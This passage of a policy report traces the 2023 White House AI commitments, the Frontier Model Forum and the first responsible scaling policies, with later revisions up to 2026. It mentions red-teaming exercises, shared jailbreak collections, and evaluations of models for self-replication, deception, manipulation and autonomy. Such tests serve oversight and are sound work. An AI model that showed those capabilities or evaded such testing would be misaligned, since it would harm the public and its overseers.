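The scope clause limits the promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, and it lists GPT-4 among those a new model would have to surpass. OpenAI could therefore keep selling GPT-4 without any new tests. The promise to red-team would first apply to GPT-4's successor, and Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI was not yet training it. The commitments gave OpenAI a reason to prepare but set no October deadline.

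Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope for this second round to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The change made sense because, under the July wording, a company that never caught up with GPT-4 could have signed and then released models without having to red-team any of them.

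The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

### What was new for OpenAI

Bloomberg Government reported that the package formalised and expanded measures that major AI firms were already taking, a description that fits OpenAI well. The forum was new, and OpenAI helped found one five days later. The promise to red-team every major release was also new in an important respect. OpenAI had chosen to test GPT-4 extensively, but it had now told the government that it would do the same for each stronger model, on a fixed list of subjects, and publish the results.

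The best argument that the pledges contributed to Preparedness is that repeated testing calls for permanent staff. A company can test one model with 50 outside experts on short contracts, but a company that must test every new model, while the possible dangers grow, has good reason to employ full-time testers. The companies also promised to advance research on safety and capability evaluations, which the text calls an open area of scientific inquiry. When it announced the pledges, OpenAI said it would continue to invest in "techniques for assessing potentially dangerous capabilities in AI models", which is close to a description of the later team's work.

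The word "continue" weakens the argument, though, and Altman had already told the Senate about the same investment in May. The pledges made a permanent team more useful but did not require one. OpenAI could have met the promise the way it had tested GPT-4, with a temporary group of experts and whatever staff were available.

### What the companies did not promise

None of the commitments mentions a new team for catastrophic risks. The closest is the seventh, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". At technology companies, such teams usually deal with abuse of existing products, and the phrase appears alongside promises about privacy and protecting children. At OpenAI, this describes Safety Systems better than Preparedness.

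The text also contains no threshold at which a company must stop. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien examined this gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They observed that the commitments do not explicitly specify how the results of red teaming should affect a decision to release a model. The commitments do not require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before that decision. They also leave unclear whether outside experts may test the final model, rather than an earlier version that may still change. The Alignment Research Center had tested an earlier version of GPT-4, and OpenAI could have arranged another test like that without breaking the commitments.

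If a company's testers found that a new model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the red-teaming commitment would require the company to report the finding, as far as it could do so responsibly. It would not stop the company from releasing the model. A release would violate the spirit of the document, whose introduction refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but that sentence sets no test that a model must pass. Bloomberg Government also noted that the firms had to report risks, not eliminate them, and needed no outside group's approval to release a model.

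The pledges could have given OpenAI a reason to later hire testers and people to write reports. But they contained no rule for holding back a model, so OpenAI could not have got such a rule from them.

Finally, the companies accepted no outside enforcement. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no benchmarks for judging whether a company had met its pledges, and the White House could not say when anyone would check. The government's chief science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, also told Axios that the government had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, and called this "a bad place to be in". Axios noted that the text left out several disputed subjects, including training data, payment for copyrighted work and the effect of AI on jobs. Ee and O'Brien pointed out another omission, which was when a company should release its model weights openly. A common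 rule would have been hard to agree on, because Meta had openly released the weights of some advanced models and most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so.

### Public promises and consumer law

The commitments carried no penalties, but breaking them could still embarrass a company. Executives from all seven companies had stood beside President Biden, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had represented OpenAI. Journalists and researchers could now compare OpenAI's behaviour with a published list. Zients was already speaking of "the next round of commitments", so a company that ignored the first round could expect to be questioned about it in the second. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted that embarrassment would be enough. He told Axios that social media had shown how readily companies offer "lip service".

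Shortly after the announcement, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the pledges were less voluntary than they looked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that make false or misleading statements to consumers. A company that breaks a public promise may have misled consumers, even if no law required the promise. The FTC had brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which set rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States, and others over voluntary principles for advertising. It judges the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting offers only partial protection. US states have nearly identical powers.

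OpenAI was more exposed than most because it had posted the full text on its own website and a press leak had just revealed that the FTC was investigating it. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency later made a similar point in general terms, warning companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers, however and wherever they made them.

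The argument probably overstates the legal risk in 2023, though its reasoning is sound. Kelley Drye cited the promise of internal and external testing as an example of one the FTC could enforce immediately. But the scope clause did not require OpenAI to run those tests until it released a model stronger than GPT-4, so it could hardly have broken that promise by October. Other promises applied at once but were vague, and it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "commit generally" to something. The FTC also protects consumers from deception, which only indirectly protects the public from a model that helps someone make a weapon.

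### The executive order of October 2023

The prospect of binding rules probably put more pressure on the companies than consumer law did. The White House's fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that the administration was developing an executive order, which the president can issue without a vote in Congress. When the second group of companies signed on 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the pledges as steps to take while the government moved "urgently on regulatory action".

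Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of the voluntary arrangement compulsory. Companies developing the largest models had to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and what their red-team tests had found. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a compute threshold of the kind Altman had called the easiest to set. Like the pledges, the order required companies to report test results but did not specify any result that would block a release.

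OpenAI announced Preparedness four days before Biden signed the executive order. The company had known for three months that an order was coming, so the expectation of one could have contributed. A company that expects to give its test results to the government will want to be sure that the tests are good. But in July the administration had said only that it was working on an order, and had refused to give a date. It is not known how much OpenAI learned privately about the order's contents, or when. The expected order is a plausible but undocumented reason for OpenAI to have acted in the autumn rather than later.

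The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*.

### How far the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of the pledges in 2025, in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. A company earned one point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero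 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest.

The 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, averaged a score of 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did red teaming that covered every risk on the list, and only they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

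OpenAI missed five points. Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats, reported its flagship model's limitations, reported the uses the model was suited to, empowered its trust and safety teams, or supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. It missed the point for teams even though Preparedness had existed for more than a year by the end of 2024. To earn that point, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Preparedness evidently did not earn OpenAI the point, which is further reason to doubt that the one phrase about teams in the pledges had much to do with Preparedness's creation.

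The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The results section of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and none got full marks. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, where eight companies scored zero. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically.

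The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A firm that keeps an excellent programme against insider threats secret, perhaps for good reasons, gets no point for it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both problems and noted that only the commitment on public reports obliged companies to publish anything.

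A harder problem is that the study has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the commitments caused the companies' conduct. OpenAI's 83% shows that it was doing most of what it had promised, but it would have scored well on red teaming and public reporting for GPT-4 before it promised anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That would make sense if the first signatories had helped to shape the text, or if the White House had written down what the leading companies already did. The researchers recommended that future commitments require companies to report how their conduct had changed from what they would otherwise have done, which nobody asked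 OpenAI to do in 2023.

### The pledges in 2026

The commitments are probably still formally in effect. Wang and colleagues noted that the revocation of Biden's order did not undo them, and by their own terms they last until regulation replaces them. Congress has passed no such law, but California has passed SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a framework the company published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. The framework covers weapons risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the protection of model weights, and much of it overlaps with the 2023 pledges. The commitments do not specify whether a state law can replace them, or what happens if a law covers only some of their eight subjects.

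In July 2023 the scope clause exempted every product on the market. The leading models of 2026 are all far more powerful than GPT-4, so the promises on testing and publication should now apply to each of them.

It is less clear whether the companies still feel bound. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories if they would keep to the pledges (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer the question, but said the company was committed to working with the Trump administration and pointed to two posts in which Altman congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. In March 2025, a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had deleted the pledges from its site, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly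 Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Co-founder Jack Clark replied that Anthropic still meant to honour them.

The legal risk has probably shrunk as well. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review investigations and past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the FTC still pursues companies that make concrete false claims about what their AI products can do. A company that falsely claimed to have tested a model for biological risks might therefore still face an FTC case, but a case over the vaguer promises of 2023 looks unlikely.

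The government has returned to voluntary arrangements. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a mixture of voluntary frameworks, executive actions and interventions at individual companies, in place of the Biden-era requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. This goes further than the 2023 pledges in one respect, because the government does some of the testing itself. But the White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only the companies that may take part will know the details, so outside researchers will not be able to score them against the text.

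## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Five days earlier, they had promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum on safety standards. They had probably decided to create the Forum before making that pledge, since four competitors could hardly have agreed on a joint body's aims and membership rules in five days. The White House may have asked for the Forum, or it may have included in the pledge a plan the companies already had. Either way, OpenAI would now be working regularly with three competitors on how to test models for dangerous capabilities.

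### Who could join

In their joint announcement, published by Anthropic (2023) among others, the founders defined "frontier models" as large machine-learning systems that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

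Nobody could meet the first condition if it were read literally. GPT-4 was one of the most advanced existing models, so it did not exceed them, and any stronger model would become an existing one once its developer released it. The founders must have meant something looser, close to the usual sense of a model at or beyond the best existing ones. That left them to decide who qualified, as Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* pointed out. The article added that Meta had some reason to complain about being left out. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founders, though all three had made the same pledge at the White House.

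Even on the looser reading, universities, civil-society groups and companies that build products on other firms' models could advise the Forum but not join it. The definition also narrowed the risks under discussion, because it excluded systems such as a bank's biased lending software or a specialised program for designing proteins, however much harm they might do. That left mainly the question of what the next general-purpose models would be able to do, which OpenAI later assigned to its Preparedness team.

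The founders did not spell this out in July. Their four objectives were to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The announcement refers to "trust and safety risks" but never mentions weapons or self-replication. The founders were more specific about their first year, when they wanted to coordinate research on subjects such as scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them) and set up secure channels for telling each other and governments about risks. They planned to focus first on a public library of evaluations and benchmarks for frontier models.

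### The first three months

On 25 October, OpenAI posted a joint statement, *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). It named Chris Meserole, who had run the Brookings Institution's programme on AI and emerging technology, as the Forum's first executive director. It also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed.

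The fund would pay independent researchers, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques that could reveal dangerous capabilities. The companies presented it as part of keeping their White House promise to help outsiders find and report weaknesses. Because the grants were for outside researchers, the fund did not require OpenAI to hire anyone.

The Forum's first technical paper, *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), was more closely connected to OpenAI's staff. It defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Each founding company contributed a case study.

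| Company | What it tested | How it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-4, then Bing Chat | More than 20 of its own experts probed the raw model; more than 50 later tested the product in weekly rounds |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 41 outside experts tested early versions and versions with safeguards still in development |
| Google DeepMind | Gopher, an earlier language model | A second language model wrote the questions; about 500,000 of them drew offensive replies |
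| Anthropic | Its own models | Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months checking whether a model could help someone cause biological harm |

These results cannot be compared. Half a million offensive replies from Gopher do not show whether it was more or less dangerous than GPT-4, because the two companies looked for different things in different ways. Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" and argued for a repeatable process that would allow meaningful comparisons between models. It had begun to turn its experts' findings into quantitative tests. OpenAI described its own exercise as early and qualitative.

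The Forum was also working on a process for developers to tell each other about dangerous capabilities. In its submission for the UK summit, OpenAI wrote that it had started the working group responsible. Developers would confidentially share evaluations, red-teaming results and other evidence when wider disclosure would be too risky. The group would begin with CBRN threats and other dangerous capabilities such as self-replication, deception and manipulation. Anthropic wrote in its case study that it was establishing its own disclosure process for national security risks. This may have been the same project, in which case OpenAI perhaps slightly overstated its role.

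### What membership asked of OpenAI

The membership conditions did not require OpenAI to create a team, but in practice its staff had to describe their tests in the same terms as the other companies. The library and the disclosure process would work only if members could run each other's evaluations.

If Anthropic told OpenAI in confidence that its newest model could correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, OpenAI would want to test its own models for the same ability quickly. Someone would also have to judge whether the two companies' results meant the same thing. Permanent staff would make this easier, as with the repeated testing promised to the White House. The working group's subjects also overlap heavily with the risks OpenAI assigned to Preparedness.

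The Forum could have contributed to the creation of the Preparedness team, but no known source shows that it did. OpenAI's submission describes the working group and Preparedness in separate passages and does not connect them, although a document about how OpenAI was meeting its commitments would have been a natural place to mention a connection. OpenAI announced Preparedness the day after the Forum's October statement, but the approaching summit could explain the timing of both announcements.

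The working group and the Preparedness team may both have come from the same concern inside OpenAI. Anthropic's lead in biological testing could have added some urgency, but OpenAI was already investing in better evaluations before the Forum existed.

### The lobbying charge

The Forum drew suspicion from the start. CNN (2023) noted that the companies were agreeing on voluntary measures just before American and European lawmakers were expected to push for binding ones. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it, because the companies knew how their models worked and regulators "will always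 be behind". He thought preventing undue influence was the lawmakers' job.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, was more critical in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She agreed that the technology industry had a poor record of overseeing itself. She preferred to build on existing experiments such as the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, rather than start again by letting companies regulate themselves.

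OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred Confino to the press release, and Anthropic did not respond. In the release, the founders had written that governments and industry agreed on the need for guardrails, and had offered to support official efforts such as the G7's work on AI. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that AI required "oversight and governance". But none of the four companies called for a law. This was weaker than OpenAI's position elsewhere. Altman had asked for licensing, and the "Frontier AI Regulation" paper, which OpenAI staff helped write, said self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. A joint statement can include only what every member accepts, so the omission shows how a forum can weaken a member's demands but is poor evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind.

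### What the Forum has done since

The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, mostly on testing models and managing severe risks, according to its *Publications*. It had also submitted five comments to US government bodies and testified once before a House subcommittee. This looks more like the work of a small technical institute than of a lobby, and the budget is consistent with that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. However, a list of publications would not include private meetings with officials, and the member companies can do their own lobbying.

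Critics could also point to the forum's governance. The founders promised an advisory board with diverse perspectives in July 2023 and again in October, but the annual report mentions no such board. It lists six board members, one from each member company, and four of them have job titles that refer to policy or to global or public affairs.

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership conditions have changed since the founding and no longer include a requirement that was literally impossible to meet. A company must now prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a track record of safety, which is harder for a newcomer to show than a commitment. Legislators instead define the frontier by the number of computing operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU law sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>,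 and that California and New York set it at 10<sup>26</sup>.

The Forum's focus has narrowed, as its definition suggested it would. It now mainly addresses significant risks to public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. Its three mandates do not include climate change or cancer, which were prominent in its founding objectives.

The safety fund has grown to $12 million. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many of which rely on photographs or microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to compare models. The founders had this kind of shared test in mind in 2023, though the promised public library does not appear on the Forum's list of publications.

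The disclosure process took much longer than the October statement implied. Members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 17 months later. It covers ways of breaking a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal models, and "capabilities of concern", such as CBRN, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The examples do not include deception and manipulation, which OpenAI had listed in 2023. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). The agreement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot check what a member has held back. The founders had wanted a channel that included governments, but the Forum's next step was a trial with other AI companies.

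Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one without permission. OpenAI confirmed it took part. Such copying can be a security problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials also estimated that it cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profits.

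The charge of forestalling regulation is harder to settle. In a brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them serve different purposes, and that each mechanism should be "precisely scoped". Its slides for a workshop of the US standards agency two days later, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), make the same distinctions and describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body. Companies that wanted to disclose as little as possible would favour a narrow reporting duty, but a regulator might also favour one to avoid receiving too many trivial reports.

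By September 2026, three of the four founders wanted a second organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for a body to test the most powerful systems before release. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

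According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Their early support for oversight counts against the simplest version of the lobbying charge, at least for these three companies in 2026. The new body would set standards for testing before release and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided. The Forum had spent three years describing good practice, and nothing in its published rules lets it stop a member from releasing a model.

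## The first responsible scaling policies, September 2023

On 19 September, Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, published a policy for acting on bad test results. Neither OpenAI's White House pledges nor its membership of the Frontier Model Forum committed it to act on such results. A week after Anthropic, ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, published a general case for such policies. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, and Anthropic thanked it for substantial advice.

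### From test result to required action

In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the basic idea is that a developer specifies what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards. It also specifies when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. A good policy covers five things:

- limits, meaning the test results that would show that going further is, or might be, unsafe;
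- the protections that the developer needs at each stage;
- procedures for catching early warning signs;
- the response if a model passes a limit, including a pause if the developer cannot improve its protections quickly;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping to the policy.

METR illustrated this with an example about biological weapons. Suppose a company finds that people with little training can use its new model to carry out most of the steps in growing a dangerous virus, while people with only a search engine fail. The White House pledges would only require the company to report the finding, but METR's kind of policy would also require it to check two safeguards.

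If the company can't reliably stop every user, including its own staff, from getting this help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If its security isn't good enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. A company with both safeguards in place could carry on, and could offer the same model for medical research.

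METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests revealed a danger. The approach depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real warning signs without constant false alarms.

It also suggested an escape clause. A company could continue past its limits if its competitors' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

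### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
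| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, but is too unreliable to help or adds little to a search engine | Test for signs of ASL-3, protect the weights against opportunistic attackers, publish model cards and train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Before training: make theft by non-state attackers unlikely, and define ASL-4. Before deployment: show that expert red teamers cannot get catastrophic help from it |
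| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic classified its best model, Claude 2, as ASL-2 and thought other companies' frontier models probably belonged at that level too. The policy therefore didn't change the products Anthropic was selling, though the company expected the ASL-3 requirements to become difficult constraints within a year or two.

Anthropic was still working with biosecurity experts to develop its tests for misuse. The test for autonomy already had a threshold of a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication. To avoid missing dangerous abilities hidden by safety training, Anthropic counted anything the model could do after further work that cost less than 1% of what its training had cost.

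Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure accounts for better methods as well as computing power, so if a new technique halves the computing power needed for the same result, each unit counts double. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that crossed the threshold just after one test would then reach about four times the threshold by the next test, which is still below the dangerous level of six times.

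If a test suggested that a model was close to ASL-3, Anthropic would activate the ASL-3 security measures and continue training, provided the measures were ready. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, but it had to amend the policy before resuming. If the model was in fact close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them.

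### The pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the White House pledges and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but only Anthropic had a public rule for when it would stop scaling. By late September, Anthropic had also published the beginnings of a list of required tests, something Altman had been unable to send Senator Kennedy in June.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped other companies would follow in a "race to the top", in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), later recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This account is favorable to Anthropic, and Amodei does not say that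 it happened with the scaling policy. But OpenAI was hiring for catastrophic-risk work that autumn, and applicants who cared about the subject could now compare the two companies.

Politicians had also begun to use the term. METR cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, whose government was about to ask the leading companies for such policies.

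The timing makes it unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. OpenAI announced Preparedness 37 days after Anthropic published its policy, a short time to plan a team, recruit an MIT professor to lead it and outline a policy. OpenAI may have known of the idea earlier. METR had been consulting several parties about it and had worked with OpenAI on GPT-4, though the examples METR gave of those parties do not include OpenAI. OpenAI had also been planning since at least June to publish more about how it reviewed models. Anthropic's policy probably sped up OpenAI's or influenced its form, but it is less likely to have prompted OpenAI to start the work.

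Anthropic (2026) later counted it as a success of its policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". DeepMind's framework appeared in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, so the claim is generous at least in that case.

### OpenAI's version

There is good evidence that OpenAI worked from the same template. When OpenAI announced Preparedness, an employee whom other users addressed as leopold advertised the team's vacancies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk. According to the post, the team was in charge of OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP), "our version of an RSP". OpenAI soon renamed the policy the Preparedness Framework.

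That was an informal remark to readers who already knew what an RSP was, and it may have exaggerated the likeness. But OpenAI also made the comparison officially in its submission for the UK summit. It explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. If researchers trained a far more capable model on the same number of chips, its dangers would go untested under a rule that required new tests only after a bigger training run.

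Anthropic's rule did not have this flaw, because a footnote in its policy defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements, and effective compute was designed to capture them. METR's broader definition also included better prompts and tools. OpenAI's objection therefore applied only to the name. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to adopt a competitor's term, though it did not say so. It evidently expected readers to wonder why its policy was not called an RSP.

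Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's December framework used effective compute to schedule its tests. Anthropic's policy also covered CBRN threats, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, three of the four risks OpenAI assigned to Preparedness. It did not cover the fourth, persuasion, and left misinformation to other parts of the company's work. Altman had told the Senate in May that he worried about models that manipulate people, so OpenAI seems to have adapted the template to concerns it already had.

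### Objections and replies

The policies divided people who worried about AI risk. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a collection of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, includes both "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

Some disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), which presumes that companies will keep scaling and can do so responsibly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, recalled that he and many others had objected to it as inaccurate, and he preferred OpenAI's name. Defenders replied that the scaling was conditional. METR wrote that a policy might require an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent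 policy to offer and that good RSPs were a concrete and necessary first step.

Other critics feared that the policies would reduce pressure for regulation. METR edited its page on 26 October, the day OpenAI announced Preparedness, after readers worried that the page seemed to present RSPs as a substitute for laws. In the revised text, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

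According to *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, critics also complained that the policies shifted the burden of proof onto people concerned about safety. They had a point, because a company with an RSP can continue until a test gives it a reason to stop, whereas the safety cases that Gary Marcus had proposed to the Senate put the burden on the developer. Anthropic's policy partly reversed this at ASL-3, where the company could not sell a model until experts had tried and failed to misuse it.

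The hardest objection to answer was that the company judges itself. Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and decided whether an alarm was false. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic appointed an officer to report to the board and the trust every quarter and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but no outsider could force one. METR answered that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could later build on the companies' experience.

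Readers of the OpenAI employee's post raised the same problem. One asked whether senior management would listen if the Preparedness team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research on artificial general intelligence, and later complained that no one had answered. Another replied that paying people to study the risks was good in itself, and that no company could solve the problem alone because its competitors would carry on.

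### Anthropic's later revisions

Anthropic soon found parts of its policy hard to follow. According to Anthropic (2026), it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. That month it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

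Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to pause whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety rules. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of its plans are now public goals instead of binding commitments. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

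The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite wrote more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that protecting the weights against state-backed attackers in time would probably have meant pausing development, potentially for years. The employee did not think Anthropic should do that while others continued. The employee, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one. The old policy had still pushed many parts of the company to work together on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

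GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* said it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The revision also showed the limits of the template OpenAI had adapted. Anthropic complied when it was practical to do so, and changed the rules before they could require a long pause. So when OpenAI came under pressure to publish such a policy in 2023, it was being pressed to accept limits that it could later remove.

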